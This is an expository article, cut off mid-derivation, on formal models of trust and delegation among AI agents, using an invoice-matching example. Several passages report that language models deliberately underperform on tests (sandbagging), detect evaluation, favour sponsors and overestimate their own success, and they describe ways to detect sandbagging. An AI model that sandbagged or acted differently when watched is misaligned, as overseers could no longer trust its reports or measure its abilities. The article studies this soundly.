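# Formal models of trust and delegation among AI agents and their human principals

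## What it means to trust an agent with a task

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. Many agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, and they have to judge whether another agent can do the work, whether it will, and how much checking is worthwhile. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the field of computer science that studies programs acting alongside one another, have built formal models of these judgements since the 1990s. They borrowed heavily from sociology, psychology and economics, where scholars had disagreed about trust between people for decades, and the same disagreements carried over into their work.

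Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an AI assistant to close the month's accounts. The assistant has 2,000 supplier invoices to match against payments, and it gives that job to another agent, B. Some of the invoices are in dollars and yen, so B gives the currency conversion to a third agent, C. The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation the whole chain ultimately works for. When the assistant hands over the invoices, it is the *trustor*, the party that relies on another for a task, and B is the *trustee*, the party it relies on. B also becomes a trustor when it brings in C.

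*Delegation* means giving another party a task on which one's own plan depends, often with the authority to carry it out. If B passes part of its task to C, that is *sub-delegation*. Delegation is risky because the delegator depends on the other party's work. If C uses last month's exchange rates, B's matches come out wrong, the assistant's accounts do not balance, and the owner, who has never heard of C, may sign a false statement.

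Trust is the trustor's private attitude, and it can be mistaken. *Trustworthiness* is how reliable the trustee actually is, whatever anyone believes. The computer scientist Stephen Marsh says that people give trust and have trustworthiness, and adds in *Pioneers*, a chapter of his textbook, that people can trust the untrustworthy (Marsh 2021). The assistant may think that B matches 99 invoices in 100 correctly when the true figure is 90. *Reputation* is a community's view of an agent, formed by pooling its members' reports. Tagliaferri and Aldini complain that computer scientists often conflate it with trust. B could have an excellent reputation among retailers and still lack the assistant's trust, because the assistant has watched B mishandle credit notes.

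Trust is also specific to a task. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, adopts the political theorist Russell Hardin's formula that A trusts B to do X, which allows A to distrust B to do Y. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, add two terms, the trustor's goal and the environment in which the trustee works. The environment matters because B may be very good at matching clean electronic invoices but poor at matching photographs of crumpled paper ones.

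### Belief, decision and act

"The assistant trusts B" can mean that the assistant believes something about B, has decided to use B, or is actually relying on B. Much confusion in the literature comes from switching between these meanings.

The assistant might think it 85 per cent likely that B will do the matching well, but it must either give B the job or not. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) propose that the trustor delegates when its degree of trust reaches a threshold, which depends on the risk it perceives and its tolerance of risk. Two assistants with the same opinion of B can therefore decide differently without either making a mistake. Marsh, in *Can We See It?*, also describes moving from a degree of trust to a decision. For example, parents who have settled on a babysitter do not keep going home from the cinema to revise their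 estimate.

The sociologist James Coleman begins his 1981–82 essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* by treating trust as the act of handing something over. His main example is a Friday-afternoon telephone call to the London merchant bank Hambros. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour, or an Amsterdam shipyard would hold his ship over the weekend, costing him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros arranged the payment in minutes, with no contract and no paper. Whatever the manager may have felt, Coleman is interested in what he did, which was to put the bank's resources at the shipowner's disposal. This let the shipowner do something otherwise impossible, and it left the bank better off if he was honest and solvent and worse off if he was not.

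Thinking highly of an agent and relying on it do not always go together. The assistant may think highly of B and still do the matching itself because the job is small. It may also rely on B despite thinking poorly of it, if B runs the only software that can read a supplier's files. Furlong reports that some economists would refuse to call this last case trust, because trust isn't needed to explain reliance when there is no choice.

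Researchers disagree about whether a trustor that checks the trustee's work is still trusting. Marsh rejects the slogan "trust, but verify" on the grounds that whoever has to verify lacks the trust the job needs. Castelfranchi and Falcone count confidence in safeguards, such as contracts and surveillance, as another part of trust, directed at the trustee's surroundings rather than at the trustee. Their usage suits delegation between programs better, because an assistant that rechecks 100 of B's 2,000 matches still relies on B for the other 1,900, and it is useful to be able to ask how many it should recheck.

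### Three traditions

Many economists and sociologists treat trust as a *subjective probability*, one party's own estimate of how likely something is. The usual reference is the social scientist Diego Gambetta. On his definition, which Marsh quotes, trust is the level of probability one agent assigns to another's performing a particular action, before it can monitor that action and in a setting where the action affects its own. Coleman turned the idea into a rule for placing bets. Let P be the probability that the trustee proves trustworthy, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. Relying on the trustee is worth P × G − (1 − P) × L on average, so a trustor with no special taste or distaste for risk should rely when

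P / (1 − P) > L / G.

Suppose B's help saves the firm €100 if the job goes well, and a botched job costs €400 to fix. L/G is then 4, and the assistant should hand over the invoices only if it estimates that P is above 0.8. If a botched job costs only €50, any P above one third is enough. Coleman remarks that P is often the least known of the three quantities, which is why merchant bankers spend so much effort gathering information.

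The rule also helps with an old disagreement about what counts as trust. The psychologist Morton Deutsch reserved the word for choices in which the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit, or L > G in Coleman's notation, so that the trustor needs P above one half. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this restriction arbitrary, because every uncertain plan that depends on someone else needs some trust, and a riskier plan needs more. They seem right, at least about delegation. If a successful job brings a gain of €100, raising the loss from a botched one from €99 to €101 meets Deutsch's condition but only slightly raises the P the trustor needs.

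Their own tradition starts from the trustor's mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), define trust as a mental state made up of particular beliefs and goals. The trustor wants something, believes that the trustee can and will bring it about, and believes that it needs the trustee or is at least better off relying on it. Only then do they compute a degree of trust, from how certain the trustor is of the relevant beliefs. In the later paper they defend this approach against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust adds nothing to talk of calculated risk. They concede that Williamson would be correct if trust were merely a probability. But the probability has to be based on something. A father worried about the young man walking his daughter home asks about the man's character and upbringing, and knows without being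 told that the colour of his car is irrelevant. A theory that begins with P cannot explain why some facts matter and others don't, or guide repairs. If the assistant gives B an 80 per cent chance because the scans are blurred, the firm should buy a better scanner, but that won't help if the doubt is that B skips the hard invoices. Coleman's rule still works with a P from any source, but an agent equipped with the rule alone would not know what to find out or what to fix.

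Economists who study contracts begin from a conflict of interest called the *principal-agent problem*. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), describes it as delegating a task to a party with different motives, who may withhold information and act against the purpose of the task. Furlong explains that trust had no place in older economic theory because everyone in a perfectly competitive market has full information, so nobody gets the chance to cheat. Williamson dropped that assumption. His economic actors cannot foresee everything, and some of them practise what he called "self-interest seeking with guile". Most may be honest, but it costs money to learn which ones are, and more money to write and police contracts against the rest. When these costs exceed the benefit of a deal, the parties forgo it, even though both would otherwise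 have gained. Trust can reduce these costs. Suppose B earns the same fee per invoice whether it looks carefully or guesses, and the assistant cannot see which it does. An economist would look for a payment scheme that makes careful work B's best choice. Contracts still require some trust, however. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that police and courts are themselves services that somebody has to buy, and one can ask why they should do what they promised. Similarly, an assistant that hires an auditing agent to check B has to trust the auditor.

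The word "agent" has different meanings in economics and AI. In contract theory, an agent is anyone who acts on a principal's behalf, such as a human bookkeeper, though many economists also use the word for any buyer or seller. In AI, an agent is a program that acts, whether or not on somebody's behalf. The assistant fits both the contract-theory and AI definitions. An economist would also call it B's principal, but in the terms set out above, the owner is the only principal in the chain. Economists assume that an agent has its own interests. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but such agents can still depart from what their users want when a developer has specified the objective badly. Models of incentives therefore apply only partly to AI agents, and how far they apply depends on who built the agent and whom it works for.

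### The first computational model

Early designers of multi-agent systems assumed that agents would be trustworthy. Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), quotes a researcher who in 1985 thought it essential that agents "are known to be trustworthy". Marsh thought this requirement unreasonable for any agent meant for use outside the laboratory. His thesis gave the first computational formalisation of trust, a set of quantities and formulas that a program could use to decide whether to cooperate with another.

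Marsh gives each agent three kinds of trust. *Basic trust* is its overall disposition to trust, formed by all its past experience and directed toward no particular agent. *General trust* is its trust in one other agent across all situations. *Situational trust* is its trust in that agent in a given situation. For example, Marsh would let his brother drive him to the airport but not fly the plane. The accounts assistant might have a basic trust of 0.3, a general trust in B of 0.6, and a situational trust in B of 0.8 for matching invoices and 0.1 for filing a tax return. If it requires a situational trust of 0.7 to cooperate on either job, it will give B only the invoices.

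All these values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excludes +1 because it would represent blind trust, which he doesn't count as trust since it involves no consideration of the other party. A zero can mean either that the assistant has never met B or that B's good and bad work have cancelled out.

Later modellers had to deal with an ambiguity in what the scale measures. Marsh says in the thesis that his values represent subjective probabilities, but the scale includes negative values, which ordinary probabilities cannot take, and in *Can We See It?* he writes that trust is not a probabilistic notion. It is therefore unclear what a trust value of 0.6 predicts about B's next hundred invoices. Castelfranchi and Falcone complain that researchers tend to quantify trust before saying what it consists of, and their criticism applies here to some extent. Marsh expected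 others to correct the formalism, and offered it partly to give them something precise to correct.

### Sub-agents and strangers

AI agents today delegate mostly within one system, where an orchestrating agent splits up a task and hands the pieces to its sub-agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe this arrangement as hard-coded and highly constrained. Developers are also building the infrastructure for open markets, where an agent could hire an unfamiliar agent that works for someone else. Tomašev and colleagues, who propose a framework for such delegation, say an agent could then do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, return to an outside agent it has come to trust, or try a new one. These options differ in expected cost and degree of confidence.

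If B is the firm's own sub-agent, the assistant needs little theory. The firm chose the model behind B and wrote its instructions. It can run B on last year's invoices, where it already knows the answers, and it can read B's logs and replace B at short notice. B has no other client to favour. The remaining question is mostly whether B is competent, but even an agent the firm owns may not behave at work as it did in tests. If developers reward a sub-agent for the number of invoices it matches, it may learn to match some incorrectly, and Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which leading language models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

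If B is a stranger hired on a market, it is harder to judge in nearly every way. Another company runs it, for purposes the assistant cannot inspect. That company chooses which test results to publish, and the praise for B may come from the company's business partners. B could vanish after a bad month and return under a new name, or hand half the work to C without telling anyone. The firm can no longer inspect B directly, so it must rely on track records, recommendations, reputation scores and contracts, all of which a dishonest party has a reason to tamper with. Most of the formal theory of trust concerns how to use such substitutes and when they are misleading.

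Before the assistant hands 2,000 invoices to a stranger like B, it first has to decide whether it is trusting B's skill, B's intention to take care, or the conditions in which B will work. It then needs evidence for that trust. Falcone and colleagues distinguish direct experience of an agent, what others report about it, and inference from the kind of agent it appears to be. If the assistant has to rely on reports, it needs to know who made them and what those parties know about matching invoices. Next, it has to weigh the risk, considering what a mistake would cost and how many mistakes a check would catch. Finally, it has to decide whether B may only read the ledger or may also change entries, pay suppliers and bring in C.

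## Separating competence from willingness

B may fail to match the invoices because it lacks the skill, because it does not make the effort, or because the bank's payment file never arrives. Castelfranchi and Falcone designed their model of trust to distinguish these cases. They define trust relative to a goal (here, a ledger in which every invoice has its payment) and an action that would achieve it (the matching). In their model, a trustor without goals cannot trust anybody, because no outcome matters to it.

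### The seven beliefs

The *competence belief* is that B can produce the result the assistant needs, and the *disposition belief* is that B will do so. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat these two beliefs as the core of trust in another party. The beliefs correspond to what other writers call *competence trust* and *willingness trust*.

Two more beliefs concern the assistant's own plans. The *dependence belief* is that the assistant needs B (strong dependence), or could manage alone but would do better with B's help (weak dependence). The *fulfilment belief* is that the ledger will end up complete. A trustor can hold this belief without knowing what will cause the outcome, as when the owner trusts that the accounts will close on time without knowing that B exists.

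The remaining beliefs describe the disposition of a trustee that has intentions. A simple conversion script runs whenever someone starts it, so its intentions are not a concern. With B, the assistant must believe that B has decided to do the matching (*willingness*), that B will not change its mind (*persistence*), and that B knows it can do the job (*self-confidence*). If B accepts the invoices in good faith on Monday but drops them on Tuesday for a client who pays more, it was willing but not persistent. Castelfranchi and Falcone include self-confidence because, they say, it is hard to trust someone who doesn't trust himself.

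*Internal trust* is confidence in B's ability and motivation. *External trust* is confidence in B's circumstances, such as that the payment file will arrive, the scans will be legible, and nobody else will edit the ledger. More of one can make up for less of the other. The assistant can hire a less reliable agent if that agent works only on a copy of the ledger, and it can send a very reliable agent into worse conditions. But Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that two cases with the same overall odds of success may still lead to different decisions, since some trustors will choose a good agent for a nearly impossible job but refuse a doubtful agent for an easy one.

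### The formula and two candidates

Castelfranchi and Falcone compute the degree of trust by multiplying the trustor's certainty in the relevant beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

willingness = intention × persistence

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Opportunity represents external trust, and the other factors represent internal trust. The product estimates fulfilment. It excludes dependence because dependence concerns whether the assistant has any reason to delegate. Self-confidence has no factor of its own.

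Suppose two agents apply for the invoice matching. One is a novice who tries hard but is poor at matching, and the other is a shirker who is excellent at it but may not make the effort. The assistant can give them a better matching tool and easier invoices, or it can pay a bonus for accuracy and monitor the work.

| | Novice | Shirker |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ability | 0.60 | 0.95 |
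| Intention | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Persistence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Degree of trust** | **0.49** | **0.49** |
| With better tools and easier invoices (ability rises to 0.90 for the novice, 1 for the shirker) | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| With a bonus and monitoring (intention rises to 1 for the novice, 0.90 for the shirker) | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The two agents start with equal scores, but each remedy helps only one of them much. Because the factors multiply, an extra 0.1 of ability adds about 0.08 to the novice's score, while complete certainty about its intention would add less than 0.03. Neither remedy alone can raise either agent's score above about 0.81, because the doubts about opportunity and persistence remain. Whether 0.73 is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

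### Williamson's objection

In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), the economist Williamson accepted this kind of arithmetic but denied that it had anything to do with trust, calling talk of trust in commerce "redundant at best". One of his examples was Coleman's banker at Hambros. *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) recounts his argument that the bank lent the money because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of future business with him. On this view, calculation explains the loan without any appeal to trust. Williamson reserved the word for family, friends and lovers, who do not monitor one another and are inclined to forgive.

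Castelfranchi and Falcone insist that a probability needs grounds. They also object that Williamson's framework can represent honour, friendship or a contract only as a reward or penalty that changes what the trustee prefers to do. The framework has no obvious place for training, which improves the trustee's ability without changing its preferences. The identical scores of the novice and the shirker support this objection.

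This is a good argument against relying on a single number, but Williamson could accept it and keep his conclusion, because the assistant's certainty about ability and its certainty about intention are both probabilities. An insurer also distinguishes losses caused by arson from those caused by faulty wiring, and nobody would call that a theory of trust. Cohen argues that a definition built from expectations about risk and benefit is calculative however the trustor formed them, so even a banker acting on a gut feeling would be calculating in the relevant sense. By that standard, the formula above is calculative too.

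Cohen argues that business can involve genuine trust, which he bases on commitment. On his account, A trusts B when A relies on B's commitment to do something and expects B to treat the commitment itself as a reason to act. A firm that skips a contract because its partner gave its word is therefore trusting the partner, whereas skipping it because the partner stands to profit anyway is a bet, even though the deal would look the same to an observer. James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, reaches a similar position from the principal's side. He argues that when safeguards cannot cover everything, the principal has to rely partly on the agent's moral disposition, which makes real betrayal possible.

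It matters little to the assistant whether this is called trust or risk analysis, as long as it keeps the factors separate. But Cohen's distinction matters in practice, because an assistant that relies on B because the job pays well should expect B to become less reliable when a better-paid job appears. If B can make a commitment, that commitment is supposed to hold even then.

### Independence and the source of the numbers

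Multiplying the factors is correct only if they are independent, and Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that they are. This assumption is hard to reconcile with their remark that trusting someone's abilities includes trusting them to create opportunities and deal with obstacles. Ability and persistence are probably correlated too, since an agent that finds the work hard has more reason to give up.

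The size of the resulting error depends on how many factors the trustor seriously doubts. Suppose the assistant is 60 per cent sure that an agent is able and 60 per cent sure that it is willing. If the two are independent, the chance that it is both is 36 per cent. If the able agents are also the willing ones, perhaps because careful companies both train and supervise their agents, the chance is 60 per cent. If able agents tend to be too busy to do the task, it could be as low as 20 per cent. With the novice and the shirker, one factor is 0.95 and the other 0.6, so the true figure must lie between 0.55 and 0.60, close to the product of 0.57. Assuming independence therefore does little harm when the trustor seriously doubts only one factor. When it doubts several, it should estimate how likely the agent is to be willing *given that it is able*, and condition each further factor on all the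 earlier ones. The product is then exact, but the assistant has to know more to estimate these probabilities.

An ability of 0.6 is also ambiguous. The assistant may be 60 per cent sure that the novice can match invoices at all, or it may be sure that the novice gets 60 per cent of them right. A trial of 20 invoices will nearly settle the matter in the first case, but in the second it will only confirm that about 800 of the 2,000 matches will be wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone define their factors as degrees of certainty in a belief, which fits the first meaning better, but a delegator with a large batch of work usually needs to know the success rate.

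They list many sources for the beliefs, including observation, reasoning, stereotypes, reputation and outward signs, but don't explain how to turn any of these into a number. The easiest source to use would be the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Their self-confidence belief suggests that this estimate should be given some weight, but a language model's estimate needs heavy correction.

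Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their poor decisions resulted from overly optimistic estimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after they had finished their work. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted success 77 per cent of the time and achieved it 22 per cent of the time.

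Newer models still overestimate their chances of success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated these chances from the task description alone, before taking any action. On the easier of two sets of command-line tasks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The assistant could therefore use B's estimates to decide which invoices to give B, but shouldn't enter them in the formula without correction. A sincere overestimate is also a different fault from unwillingness, and a bonus for accurate work would not remove it.

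### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control it. The paper names three qualities that make a trustee seem trustworthy. *Ability* is skill within a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit to itself. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

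Mayer and colleagues describe a junior employee choosing a mentor. A manager who knows the company well and has firm principles may still use the employee's confessions of past mistakes to benefit the company rather than the employee. A kind manager who knows nobody useful may do damage. Ability, integrity and benevolence can vary separately, though Mayer and colleagues do not claim that the three are unrelated. They expect integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when the trustor can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more as the parties deal with each other directly.

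Ability in Mayer and colleagues' scheme closely matches Castelfranchi and Falcone's competence belief. Benevolence and integrity are reasons why a trustee might be willing, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone's intention factor is a single number whatever the reason. A bonus that raises the shirker's intention from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore raises the degree of trust in it. Mayer and colleagues would regard much of that increase as cooperation without trust, because it comes from external controls and may disappear when they are removed. Their distinction is more useful for predicting what happens after conditions change. However, they leave open how low one quality can fall before trust fails. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula gives a definite answer because it multiplies the factors, so a factor near zero makes the score low however high the others are.

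The concept of benevolence does not apply well to an agent hired from a stranger. B has no history with the firm and its operator has other clients, so the assistant has little reason to expect special goodwill. Integrity is easier to check, because the assistant can find out whether B applies its published matching rules the same way to every client and whether its reports agree with its logs.

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) compared five theories of trust with the internal workings of a language model. They generated one-line stories in which one software engineer did or did not show a quality, such as willingness, towards another. They ran the stories through GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, and measured how closely its internal pattern for each quality resembled its pattern for trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone's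 concepts were closest to trust on average, followed by Marsh's. The experiment covers only how one small, old model associates ideas. An agent with the same associations could still ignore half the beliefs in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory when it delegates.

### What a language model is willing to do

*Trust Theory* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2010) presents a general theory of trust for which information technology is "just an application", and it takes its notion of intention from human psychology. The assistant needs to know which behaviour B's training favours, what other instructions B has received, and whose interests those instructions serve. It does not have to settle whether B has intentions in the human sense.

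Training leaves a model with standing tendencies, which researchers call *propensities*. Unlike an ability, a propensity can be too strong. When matching invoices, an agent that is too ready to answer will guess at an illegible scan, while one that is too cautious will send back hundreds of readable ones. The formula can't represent this because more willingness always raises the score. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent trained to please and to follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge or refuse a request. B's acceptance of the job is therefore weak evidence that B can do it.

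Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a formula that allows for excess. The standard model of ability makes the chance of success σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). It rises steadily with ability. For a propensity θ they give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

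P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r is half the distance between the limits, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for tasks that tolerate only a narrow range. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success certain at the midpoint. Suppose readiness to answer runs from −3 to +3 and invoice matching tolerates values from −1 to +1, with a = 1. An agent at 0 succeeds with probability 1, an agent at +1 with probability 0.57, and an agent at +2 with probability 0.07. The last probability is low because the agent is too ready to answer, not because it lacks skill at matching.

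Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used easy questions so that lack of ability would seldom explain a wrong answer. Models differed considerably even without instructions on how to behave. On the risk scale, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is highly reckless, while several others were slightly cautious. The team then tried to raise or lower each tendency in twelve models through system prompts, which are standing instructions set by an operator. In most cases the measured tendency followed the prompt closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. A company that runs B can therefore change much of B's willingness by editing a system prompt that the assistant never sees.

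Knowing these tendencies modestly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right. For models with neutral instructions, adding the propensity ratings to the ability ratings raised the average prediction score from 0.673 to 0.693, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was 0.019 when the benchmark was unfamiliar to the predictor, and there was no reliable gain on familiar ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where an agent acts on its own, but they did not test this. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits and provides rubrics and test items that others can use.

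Instructions can also give a model a reason to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI, describes two such experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under other instructions. In the other, a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. The testers supplied the reason in both experiments, so the results are poor evidence that models hold back on their own account. They do show that an able model will hold back when its instructions conflict, and B may be working under instructions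 from its operator, the assistant and another client at once.

Those instructions may serve someone else's business. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. Adding about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's request removed the sponsorship effect in every model, so the models had been able to give an unsponsored answer all along. Harmful sponsored products were an exception, and educating users offers no remedy there. If B's operator earned a commission from one payment company, B might similarly favour that company when two payments could fit an invoice, and testing how well B reads invoices would not reveal the cause.

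### Telling inability from unwillingness

When B gets a match wrong, the error looks the same whether B could not do better or did not try. A success is more informative because, luck aside, it requires every factor to be present. After a failure, the trustor tends to blame whatever it already doubted. Under the formula, the novice fails with probability 1 − 0.487 = 0.513 and lacks ability with probability 0.4. Given a failure, the chance that ability was missing is therefore 0.4/0.513, or 78 per cent, while the chance that intention was missing is only about 10 per cent. For the shirker, the two figures are swapped. Two assistants with different doubts about the same agent could therefore see the same mistake and become more convinced of opposite explanations.

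To tell whether B was unable or unwilling to do a task well, we need an observation that the two explanations predict differently. One way to get one is to change B's reasons while keeping the task the same, as the sponsorship experiments did. If B does much better once it has a bonus or a clearer instruction, it had the ability. If it does no better, the result is ambiguous, because the new reason may have been too weak.

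Clinical psychologists use another method, giving multiple-choice questions to patients who may be faking an impairment. Someone who truly doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, so a score well below chance means the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. If the assistant asks B 100 times which of two payments fits an invoice, guessing should give about 50 correct answers, and 35 or fewer only about twice in a thousand such tests.

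*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right answers as a faking patient would. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) then shuffled the options to see whether a model's choices followed the letter or the content. It warns that a sufficiently capable model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of an honest one. So although a score far below chance is strong evidence of unwillingness, an ordinary score does not rule it out.

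Repeating the same task gives further evidence of whether an agent is unable or unwilling to do it correctly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into *bias*, a consistent pull towards a particular wrong answer, and *variance*, inconsistency between attempts. It associates bias with the pursuit of a wrong objective and variance with failures more like industrial accidents. If B assigns a disputed invoice to the same wrong supplier nine times in ten, the assistant should ask whether anyone benefits. But bias can also come from ignorance. An agent that always reads 03/04 as the third of April, when the supplier means the fourth of March, will repeat the mistake even if it is trying to get the date right.

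The assistant can also use the remedies as a test. It can give B four batches of 50 invoices, one for each combination of clean or blurred scans and with or without notice that it will check every match. If B makes 20 errors in each blurred batch and 5 in each clean one, whether or not it expects a check, the firm should spend money on better scans and tools. If B makes fewer errors only when it expects a check, it could already do the work. The unannounced batches should look like ordinary work. Tomašev and colleagues note that frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated.

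## Stating trust in logic and checking what follows

The assistant can use numbers to help it choose between a novice and a shirker, but they do not determine what it may conclude when B reports that the invoices match, or whether it should trust C because B does. Some researchers therefore write the beliefs that make up trust as logical formulas. A person or a program can then derive what follows from them, and sometimes finds that a rule that looks harmless has unwanted consequences.

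### Operators for belief, goals and action

Ordinary logic builds statements with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). A *modal logic* adds operators such as "the assistant believes that". If A stands for the assistant and m for "the invoices match the payments", then Bel(A, m) means that the assistant believes m, which can be true even when m is false.

Logicians explain belief using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Before B reports, m is true in some of the worlds the assistant considers possible and false in others, so the assistant believes neither m nor ¬m.

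The standard logic of belief has four axioms, none of which requires an agent's beliefs to be true. An agent that believes both p and p → q also believes q. It never believes a contradiction. If it believes p, it believes that it believes p, and if it does not believe p, it believes that it does not believe p.

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, use this logic to give Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory an exact form. They add operators for preference, time and action:

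| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pref(A, p) | A prefers that p be true |
| Eventually p, Henceforth p | p will be true at some time; p is true from now on |
| After(B:match, p) | p is true after every possible execution of the matching by B |
| Does(B:match, p) | B is about to do the matching, and p will be true afterwards |

The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, so Does(B:match, ⊤) means that B is about to do the matching. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, which cannot be true after any execution, so After(B:match, ⊥) means that B cannot do the matching.

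### Trust now and standing trust

Let g be "the ledger balances". On the definition of Herzig and colleagues, the assistant trusts B to do the matching in order to achieve g when four conditions hold:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| The assistant has the goal g | Pref(A, Eventually g) |
| It believes that B is able to do the matching | Bel(A, ¬After(B:match, ⊥)) |
| It believes that the matching, once done, will achieve g | Bel(A, After(B:match, g)) |
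| It believes that B intends to do the matching | Bel(A, Pref(B, Does(B:match, ⊤))) |

Opportunity affects the two middle conditions. B cannot run the match without the payment file, and a finished match may not balance the ledger if somebody else is editing it. Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted to keep B's skill separate from its circumstances, but the formulas do not record which is at fault.

The second condition is needed because After(B:match, g) covers every possible execution, so it is true by default if no execution is possible. Without the second condition, an agent locked out of the ledger would count as having the power to balance it.

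Herzig and colleagues hold that an agent that can do something and intends to will do it, or at least try. If the agent does perform the action, the assistant's three beliefs together imply that the ledger will balance. Castelfranchi and Falcone listed this fulfilment belief separately, but here it follows from the other three.

The definition concerns one job at one moment, which Herzig and colleagues call *occurrent trust*. The assistant may also trust B in the middle of the month, when it has no invoices to match. For this they define *dispositional trust*, in which the assistant does not rule out having the goal one day, and believes that B will be able, effective and willing whenever certain conditions hold. Its belief about B's ability, for example, becomes

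Bel(A, Henceforth(k → ¬After(B:match, ⊥))),

where k might be "the payment file has arrived". The condition for willingness might be that B believes the assistant wants the work done.

At the end of the month, the assistant's standing trust in B leads to trust in B for the present job. The assistant now has the goal and believes that the payment file has arrived. Whatever holds from now on also holds now, so it believes that B is able to do the matching if the file has arrived, and therefore that B is able to do it. The same argument yields the other two beliefs, provided the assistant believes their conditions hold. The converse fails, because trusting B with today's invoices does not imply trusting it with next month's.

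Herzig and colleagues point out that, under their definition, the assistant could have standing trust in B that it can never use. This would happen if B can work only after the bank sends its file on the third, but is willing to work only until B's contract ends on the second. They fix this by requiring that the assistant consider it possible for all the conditions to hold together when it has the goal.

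They define reputation in the same way, with a group's goal and beliefs in place of the assistant's. They take a group to believe something when its members publicly accept it. Each member must then believe that the group holds the view, but need not share it. For example, all the retailers in a trade association could publicly accept that B is trustworthy while privately doubting it. The assistant's own trust in B doesn't follow from B's reputation in this logic, so an assistant that wants to use reputations needs a further rule.

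The definition applies better to work than to testimony. In *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, Leturc and Bonnet (2018) consider a trustee whose action is to tell the trustor something. The result of that action is that the trustor believes what it was told, so the definition requires the trustor to have that belief as a goal. The assistant would have to want to believe that the invoices match, whether or not they do.

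### From a report to a belief

Liau (2003), in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems*, deals with testimony directly. His logic has operators for belief, for acquiring information and for trust. Told(A, B, p) means that the assistant has the information p from B, and Trust(A, B, p) means that it trusts B's judgement on whether p is true. Liau does not define trust through beliefs about B's skill or intentions. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, set out his main axioms roughly as follows:

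| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Bel(A, Told(A, B, p)) ∧ Trust(A, B, p) → Bel(A, p) |
| Awareness | Trust(A, B, p) → Bel(A, Trust(A, B, p)) |
| Symmetric trust (optional) | Trust(A, B, p) → Trust(A, B, ¬p) |
| Cautious trust (optional) | Trust(A, B, p) → Bel(A, (Told(A, B, p) → Bel(B, p)) ∧ (Bel(B, p) → p)) |
| Transferability (optional) | Bel(A, Trust(B, C, p)) → Trust(A, C, p) |

When B reports that the invoices match, the assistant can reason as follows:

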